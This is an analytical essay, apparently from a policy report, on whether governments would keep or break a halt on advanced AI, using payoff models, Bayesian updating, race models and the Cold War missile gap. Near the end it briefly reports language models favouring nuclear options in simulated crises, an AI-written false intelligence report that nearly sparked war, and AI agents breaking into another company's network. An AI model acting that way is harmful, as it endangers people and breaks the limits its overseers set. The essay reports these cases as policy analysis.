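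The break-even point is a 15% chance of a decisive advantage, and small differences of opinion can change whether a government defects. If it gives each of the five steps in the case for a decisive advantage a 70% chance, the overall chance is about 17%, so it defects. At 65% per step, the overall chance falls to about 12% and it complies. No intelligence agency could reliably tell its government which estimate was right.

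A government that doubts the edge would be decisive may still defect. Suppose it sees a 5% chance of a decisive edge and a 60% chance of a modest edge worth 20, such as better odds in a war over Taiwan. The modest edge adds 12 to its expected gain, bringing the total to 17, so it defects.

A long halt also has to survive changes of leader. If each new leader had a 10% chance of believing in the military advantage strongly enough to defect, the chance that at least one of the next six would defect is about 47%. The halt lasts only if every leader with the power to break it is sceptical enough of the advantage or faces serious enough consequences for defecting.

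### Greed and fear

A government might defect because it wants the edge for itself, or because it is afraid that its rival will get it. To separate greed from fear, suppose that dominating its rival is still worth 100 to a government, but being dominated would cost it 300. Whoever defects alone has some chance of a decisive edge, and if both defect, neither gets it. The government's expected benefit from defecting is then:

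| Believed chance of a decisive edge | If the rival complies | If the rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 12 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 |
| 30% | 30 | 90 |

Defection still lowers a government's payoff by 15. The government that puts the figure at 30% defects out of greed, whatever it thinks its rival will do. The one that puts it at 4% always complies. The one that puts it at 10% would prefer to comply, but defects if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival is cheating.

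That last government therefore has to guess what its rival believes. If it thinks the rival puts the chance at 30%, it expects the rival to cheat, so it cheats first. But the rival might also put the chance at 10% and be making the same guess about the first government. Both could then break a halt they would otherwise have kept, because each misjudged what the other believed.

Something similar may have happened with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, though Abraham and colleagues mention the convention as an example of rivals restraining themselves because they recognised a shared danger. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme and later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were doing the same, although President Nixon had ended their offensive programme in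 1969. One official's belief doesn't explain a government's decision, but it shows that people inside a secret programme can see their cheating as self-defence.

A government that is very sceptical about the edge has little reason to defect out of either fear or greed, as the 4% row shows. But a rival that wrongly thinks it has a decisive edge may still make threats or start a war it can't win, and both sides would suffer.

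Experts disagree about whether uncertainty makes defection more likely. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large it was or how long it would last, and so would be less tempted to do anything dramatic with it. Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, because states could misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. Both views could be right, because a state unsure of its own lead would be less tempted to exploit it, but would be more likely to defect out of fear if it didn't know what its rival was doing.

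*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. That doubt is less reassuring about defection than about war, because a government could start a secret training run on a suspicion that it would never accept as grounds for an attack.

### What leaders appear to believe

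RAND has run exercises that show how beliefs about the advantage might affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants had to advise the American president. They first learned that China was starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed that it had already reached AGI and asked for government support.

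Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether an advantage would last, which suggests they didn't think it already could.

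We'd expect this pattern if beliefs drive decisions, but it doesn't prove that they do. People who already distrust China may be more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favour an aggressive response. The participants also weren't deciding whether to break a treaty, and they faced no consequences for their advice.

Public statements by Americans are mixed. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, as Abraham and colleagues note. Dario Amodei argues that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead, which is an argument from fear. But Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has said that China is probably many years behind in chips. If the American government believed that, it would have little reason to fear a secret Chinese project, although it might be more tempted to exploit its own lead.

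Some American experts take the fear very seriously. Jacob Stokes, a security analyst, wrote in 2026 that if China came close to AGI through a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres involved. A proposal like this could affect what Chinese officials think Americans believe, even though it doesn't show what the president believes.

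All of these people have incentives to say what they say. Amodei, for example, runs a company that competes with Chinese ones. Mueller warns that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate what AGI will do, because that attracts investment, and that they influence perceptions much more than the American government does.

The evidence about Chinese beliefs is mostly indirect. SCSP, an American organisation that promotes US technological competitiveness, describes in its *AGI Memo* (2025) two Chinese national programmes that openly aim to build AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It also cites President Xi's statements that China needs to lead the world in AI by 2030. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence with more than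 $53 billion in investment.

These plans show that China wants to lead in AI, but a country could want that for economic reasons alone. None of them shows that Xi thinks AGI would let China defeat the United States, or that he fears the reverse. Delaney, an outside analyst, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence, but this is Delaney's judgement, not a report of what Chinese leaders have said.

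The Chinese armed forces have placed many small orders for prototypes, which suggests that they expect steady gains rather than a single breakthrough. Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the United States reach AGI first, because Chinese leaders could expect to copy it and make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. If China thought this way, it would put more effort into spying than into racing. It would also have little reason to be the first to defect from a halt, because the United States, which it planned to follow, would have stopped.

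The two governments are at least willing to talk, and CNAS (2026) says the prospects for AI diplomacy have improved since their leaders met in May. But talking commits a government to little, so one that secretly expected AI to bring it dominance might also agree to talks.

### How real gains shape beliefs

The real advantage still matters, though Mueller's argument could suggest that it hardly does. Governments form their beliefs partly by watching wars and tests, where real gains tend to show up. After the war with Iran, no defence ministry could reasonably think that AI made no difference to targeting.

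A single test could change a decision. Return to the government that complies because it puts the chance of a decisive edge at 5%. Suppose it sees a striking demonstration, such as a model breaking into a well-defended network. It thinks it would have an 80% chance of seeing a demonstration like this if a decisive edge were possible, and a 20% chance if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, its estimate rises to

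(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

This is just above the break-even point of 15%, so the government now defects. A halt triggered by such a demonstration would therefore begin when sceptical governments had the most reason to change their minds.

The government could also be reading too much into the test. If it thought such a demonstration was 40% likely even without a decisive edge, its estimate of the chance of a decisive edge would rise only to about 10%, and it would keep complying. What AI can actually do limits what tests can show, but leaders still have to decide what the results mean for a war.

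Real gains also affect whether a government keeps defecting. Suppose a government defects because it believes there's a 30% chance that a decisive edge is possible. If it is possible, the government expects each year of work to have a 50% chance of producing a clear sign of it. After a year with no sign, its estimate should fall to 18%, then to 10% after two years and 5% after three. As the estimate fell, a sensible government would start to see the project as a mistake and stop paying for it.

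By then it may be too late to save the halt, since a rival that found the project in its second year might have started its own. A government can also continue a project after the belief that made it start has turned out to be false. Many of the scientists who pushed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued because the United States was close to having one.

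The outcome of a defection depends on the kind of advantage actually available. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains for the first country to reach AGI from advantages that reinforce themselves. If the gains are temporary, the rival catches up, and other governments learn that defection brings little benefit. If they reinforce themselves, the defector was right, and its rivals may never be able to restore the halt. Leaders who overestimate the advantage can therefore learn from experience, but those who underestimate it may not find out until another country has won.

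In a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that if AGI can't overcome nuclear deterrence, states have less reason to take costly or extreme measures for fear that a rival will get it first. Even if he is right about what AGI can do, this would prevent a defection only if the leaders considering one agreed with him.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose reducing the real advantage instead. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. These defences would reduce what a defector could gain even if it didn't know about them. If it knew about them beforehand, it would also have less reason to defect.

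## Whether correcting beliefs would make agreement easier

If leaders break a halt because they overestimate what they would gain from winning an AI race, better information might help the halt last. This argument builds on two claims by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that racers may overestimate this gain and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. A government that expected less from AI would be less tempted to break the halt. It would also be less afraid of a rival breaking it, because the rival would gain less too.

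To see how much a correction could achieve, take again a government for which dominating its rival is worth 100, being dominated costs 300, and defecting costs 15. If it puts the chance of a decisive edge at *p* and the chance that its rival is cheating at *q*, it defects when

*p* × (100 + 200*q*) > 15

| Believed chance of a decisive edge | The government defects if it thinks the chance of cheating is above |
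|---|---|
| 30% | it defects in any case |
| 12% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 8% | 44% |
| 6% | 75% |
| 5% or less | it never defects |

A government that lowers its estimate of the chance of a real military advantage from 30% to 12% is no longer tempted to cheat a partner that keeps to the halt. But it would still break the halt if it thought there was a one-in-eight chance that the partner was cheating. At 6%, it would keep to the halt despite a lot of suspicion. Correcting beliefs could therefore replace some inspections, but only if the correction is large.

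There may be less to correct in China than in the United States. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, most reports of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition with no looming moment of defeat. By contrast, President Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in *Bessent*, an Epoch Times story (Frudd, 2026). SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

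### Ways to correct a belief

The most direct way to correct beliefs about AI's military advantage is a net assessment, which estimates how two forces would fare against each other instead of counting one side's weapons. An assessment would be independent if the people doing it neither sold AI nor commanded the forces that want it. They might start with published results from war, which are available without a rival's agreement. For example, strike totals from the war in Iran fell far short of the capacity claimed for the Maven targeting software. But governments choose what to publish, and all the Iran figures come from the American side.

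Joint tests could provide evidence that no war has provided yet. American and Chinese testers could run the same model against a simulated network defended by a live security team, which AISI's hardest range didn't have. They could agree beforehand on what result would count as evidence of a military advantage, so that neither side could reinterpret it afterwards. A simulated network wouldn't reveal either side's real defences, but for the same reason generals may doubt that the result applies to real networks.

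Officers could also tell their foreign counterparts how hard it has been to put AI to use, without revealing a weapon. Chinese defence experts have already published frank accounts of their problems. But an army that wanted its enemy to relax would make the same complaints.

It would help if outsiders could tell military AI from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that the two are often the same software, so inspectors looking for military AI would also see a country's economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. That would make it easier to judge what a rival's army has openly fielded, but it wouldn't expose a secret project, which would leave the watermark off.

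### Why leaders might not be persuaded

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when both would be better off settling on the war's likely outcome. One of his answers was that each side knows its own strength better than its enemy does, and gains by misrepresenting it. A weak state bluffs to get a better deal, and a strong one may hide a weapon that would stop working once the enemy knew about it. Software flaws are an extreme case, because a target that is shown one knows what to repair. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) describe earlier models in which states keep their capabilities secret to bargain better, even when secrecy makes war more likely.

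A government should give little weight to what its rival says about the rival's own AI, but it can give more to evidence that is hard to fake, such as an inspector's count of chips. It can also learn a lot from its own armed forces, which know how long it takes to build a drone factory, retrain a brigade or patch a warship. Those times limit what the rival could do quickly.

Military planners have another reason to ignore a reassuring estimate, because one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. In the example above, an unnecessary secret project means a loss of 15, while being dominated means a loss of 300. A planner who assumes that the rival is cheating will therefore defect at any estimate above 5%, so cutting the estimate from 30% to 10% doesn't change the decision. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recommend this kind of planning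 and note that national security leaders rarely get to choose what to care about.

But a planner who assumes the worst about a rival's AI ought to assume the worst about a hurried project at home too, including that nobody will be able to control what it builds. A state can also protect itself in less drastic ways than defecting, such as repairing its networks or keeping a research team and a plan ready in case the other side breaks the agreement.

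A sceptic can't offer proof, either. Nobody can rehearse a disarming nuclear strike, as Fearon points out, and this also means that nobody can show in peacetime that one would fail. That uncertainty should make an attacker hesitate, but it won't stop a government from training a model to see what it can do. A test can still be useful without settling the whole question. If each step in the five-step argument for a decisive advantage has a 70% chance of holding, the overall chance is about 17%. If a test in which security teams kept catching the model cut just one step to 30%, the overall chance would fall to about 7%.

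Some of the people who brief leaders also benefit from high estimates. Karl Mueller's warning about AI companies applies to armed services too, because a service that wants new weapons has a motive to describe an enemy as dangerous. Governments can partly correct for this by getting estimates from bodies with opposing interests, and by recording forecasts and checking later who was right.

However, experts with nothing to sell can underestimate AI. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest range, but two did. An adviser who used that prediction to reassure a minister in the summer would have had to correct it in December. The argument that accurate beliefs would make agreement easier depends on leaders overrating AI, but accurate information could just as well lead a complacent government to realize that it has underrated AI.

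If so, the halt would have to rely on inspections and penalties, and it's better for governments to learn this before they sign. A halt that lasted only because its members were badly informed could end with the next striking demonstration.

### When knowing more raises the risk

A formal model gives another reason to doubt that correcting beliefs would make agreement easier. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger increases as the teams know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

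They assumed that the team with the best performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in a race between two states. Each state has a research capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is *x* − *s*, so safety slows it down. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − η, where η (enmity) measures how much the state minds losing.

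The chance that the first state wins is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead in performance))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance wins it. (A decisive race in this sense needn't bring a decisive strategic advantage.) If *m* is 0, the winner is random. If *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. If *m* is extremely high, the better performer always wins, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

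In that extreme case, when each state knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, the results are:

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | none |

Publishing capabilities can make a race more or less dangerous, because rivals cut corners to get ahead if they discover that they are close but have little reason to if they discover that they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing increases risk overall only in highly decisive races, those with an *m* above about 6 in their main example. In less decisive races, states take fewer risks when they can see each other's capabilities than when they know only their own. When neither state knows even its own capability, the risk is never higher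 than when each knows only its own.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct American beliefs about China. In September, Trump said that the United States leads "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By most measurements, China is four to ten months behind. If Trump accepted the lower figures, he might conclude that a decisive advantage was out of reach. In a highly decisive race, he might instead conclude that China was so close that staying ahead was worth any risk.

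Although evidence of a close race makes the race more dangerous in this model, evidence that coming second is bearable makes it safer. With the gap at 0.45, making second place less bad by lowering η from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%. The hopeful argument depends on evidence that coming second is bearable, but a test that compares two countries' models may supply both kinds at once. The two papers also model races that are already under way, in which nobody can agree to stop, so they are only a rough guide to a halt.

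Sarah Kreps thinks ignorance is the greater danger, especially in the long period of uncertainty before AGI. She starts from the security dilemma described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which a state arms to protect itself, its rival can't tell that the purpose is defensive, and both end up less safe. She argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI makes the dilemma worse because progress happens in code, data and private computing clusters, where nobody can count it the way they count missiles.

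Kreps therefore prefers to move quickly, as long as governments can track one another's progress through signs such as published evaluations, the size of training runs and energy use. She concedes that a state that reveals its progress while its rival does not may be worse off, and suggests small, verifiable steps. She also hopes that AGI could help by simulating for leaders how a rival would interpret their next move.

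A decades-long halt would prolong the period that worries her. But the ambiguity she describes comes from secrecy rather than slowness, and a halt that included monitoring data centres and counting chips would let the two sides see much more of each other than they do now. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues that speed is itself dangerous because rushed competitors neglect safety.

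AI advice could also make misunderstandings worse. War on the Rocks (2026) cites research in which some language models leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. It also reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China during the Iran campaign.

### The missile gap

The best-known case of a corrected belief about a rival's weapons is the missile gap. In October 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He was bluffing, hoping the United States would think it was far behind and give way. Instead, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the Americans hurried to build missiles of their own. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in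 1960.

An American spy satellite returned its first film in August 1960. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Even that was too high, since Emery-Xu and colleagues put the real numbers that year at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones, a tenfold gap in America's favour.

The United States kept building these missiles after it learned that it was not behind. It had more than 1,000 by 1965, so at least 96% of them arrived after it learned this. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame the build-up on the American belief that the country was behind. That belief can explain why the build-up began, but not why it continued after the belief was corrected.

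Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, said in a 1967 speech that the Soviet Union had very few missiles in 1961 but had the factories to make many more. He had no evidence that it planned to, but he couldn't be sure that it didn't, because satellites could count missiles but couldn't show what Khrushchev would order next. So he insured against a Soviet buildup. He added that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

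Domestic politics mattered too. The journalist David Halberstam later wrote that McNamara defended 950 missiles to Kennedy as the smallest number he could get through Congress. The new information still had some effect, because McNamara also held the force well below what the Air Force wanted.

Correcting the belief did not calm the Soviet side either. In October 1961 the American government announced publicly that it knew it was ahead, and Khrushchev learned from this that his bluff had failed. A year later he put missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the shortage at home. By then neither government had much doubt about who had more missiles, although Kreps lists Cuba among the crises that came from uncertainty.

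A government in a halt would face the same problem as McNamara, because proof that its rival has no secret project today doesn't show that the rival won't start one next year. But unlike in 1961, a halt can limit the means of a build-up. If inspectors know where the chips are, the government has less need to prepare for a secret project. Satellite photographs eventually helped in a similar way. They had not stopped the arms race by themselves, but they let the two superpowers verify the limits on missile launchers that they agreed to in 1972.

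### Making a first move pay less

RAND's Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, is meant to reduce what a rival could actually gain, so that less depends on what its leaders believe. Mueller had earlier sorted the ways of preventing an attack on AI facilities into making it fail, punishing it and rewarding restraint. Rideout relies mainly on making an attack fail. It borrows from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive an attack made a first strike pointless even for a government that believed the worst of its enemy.

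If better defences cut the value of a decisive edge from 100 to 50, a government that expected its rival to comply would defect only if it put its chance of getting the edge above 30%, up from 15%. It could therefore comply even if it still had an exaggerated view of AI. It would have to know about the defences, but some are easy to demonstrate. Seeing a power grid keep running through a cyberattack is more convincing than reading that such attacks are overrated.

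*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, sets out a similar strategy in more detail. He proposes that the United States harden, hide and disperse AI facilities, add backups, protect critical infrastructure, and train people to work when their systems fail. It would also keep the ability to retaliate and formally promise not to attack China's AI programme.

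Patched networks and spare power supplies would help a halt by reducing what a cheat can achieve. Hidden and dispersed data centres would undermine it by making cheating easier, because inspectors have to find the chips before they can count them. Concealment would also break the MIRI draft's rule that anyone with more than a few AI chips must keep them in a monitored facility.

An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that Beijing might see American hardening as preparation for a breakout. It offers no evidence about Chinese thinking, but the worry is reasonable. Missile defence raises the same suspicion, because a shield also helps a state that plans to strike first. The review's other main objection is that an AI that kept improving itself might outpace any defence. In that case, Rideout and the argument that enemies will adapt would fail for the same reason.

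### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, though neither has proposed a halt. At their summit in Washington in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). CBS News reports that the two governments also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

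War on the Rocks classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and unverified. They wouldn't limit either side's AI or change the balance between the two. Such measures have been useful before. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. But these measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

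The incident channel could reduce the fear of betrayal. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. During a halt, it might also stop Beijing from thinking that a forbidden project had produced the agents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home and then agree on which ones to pass on.

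The two governments could learn how much AI is worth in a war by using the dialogue to compare test results or their experience of fielding AI, but the channel wouldn't give them that information. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the easiest place to start is with how each country sees the risks. Talking about military value would be harder, because it involves the lead that Trump says he is "not looking to open" up to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations allow, partly because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

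Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Nobody has said publicly what counts as "involved" or "major".

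If both armies followed the understanding, commanders would still have to approve important attacks, which would limit how much either side could gain from speed. Each side might then fear the other less. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants AI to help it act faster than its enemies, and he supports clear limits on what machines may decide. But a planner who prepares for the worst would ignore the promise, because a government could drop the rule within hours of a war starting and no inspector could tell whether an officer had thought about a strike before approving it.

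According to Frudd, Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead in AI. Trump made his remark about winning on the same day. The two governments are therefore discussing what AI might do by mistake while the American president tells the public that the winner takes everything. Chinese officials trying to work out what he believes also hear this.

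### Talking down the reason for a halt

Leaders will want a halt only if they take AI seriously. A leader who became convinced that AI hardly matters in war would have less reason to cheat on a halt, but might also see no point in restraining a valuable industry. Trump has said he is open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

The model by Roussel and colleagues shows how correcting a leader's beliefs could fail to preserve a pause. As in the earlier example, a leader who rates the harm from a catastrophe at 1 would keep a mutual pause after a briefing that lowered their estimate of the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7. But if the leader also concluded from the briefing that AI is too weak to do much damage, and lowered their estimate of the harm to 0.7, the pause would still break, because keeping it requires an estimate of roughly 0.8.

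An adviser can avoid this by arguing that the winner might lose control of what it built, which makes winning less valuable and the danger greater. It's harder to argue that superintelligence could destroy humanity but would be of little use to an army, since an AI that could overpower every government could presumably overpower one. The two claims are more compatible for a model at the halt threshold, which might add little to an army that needs years to adopt it and still be dangerous because it can help build its successor.

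An adviser who wants a halt has a motive to understate the military value of AI, much as companies have a motive to exaggerate it. A government that noticed this would trust the next reassuring assessment less, even if it was right.
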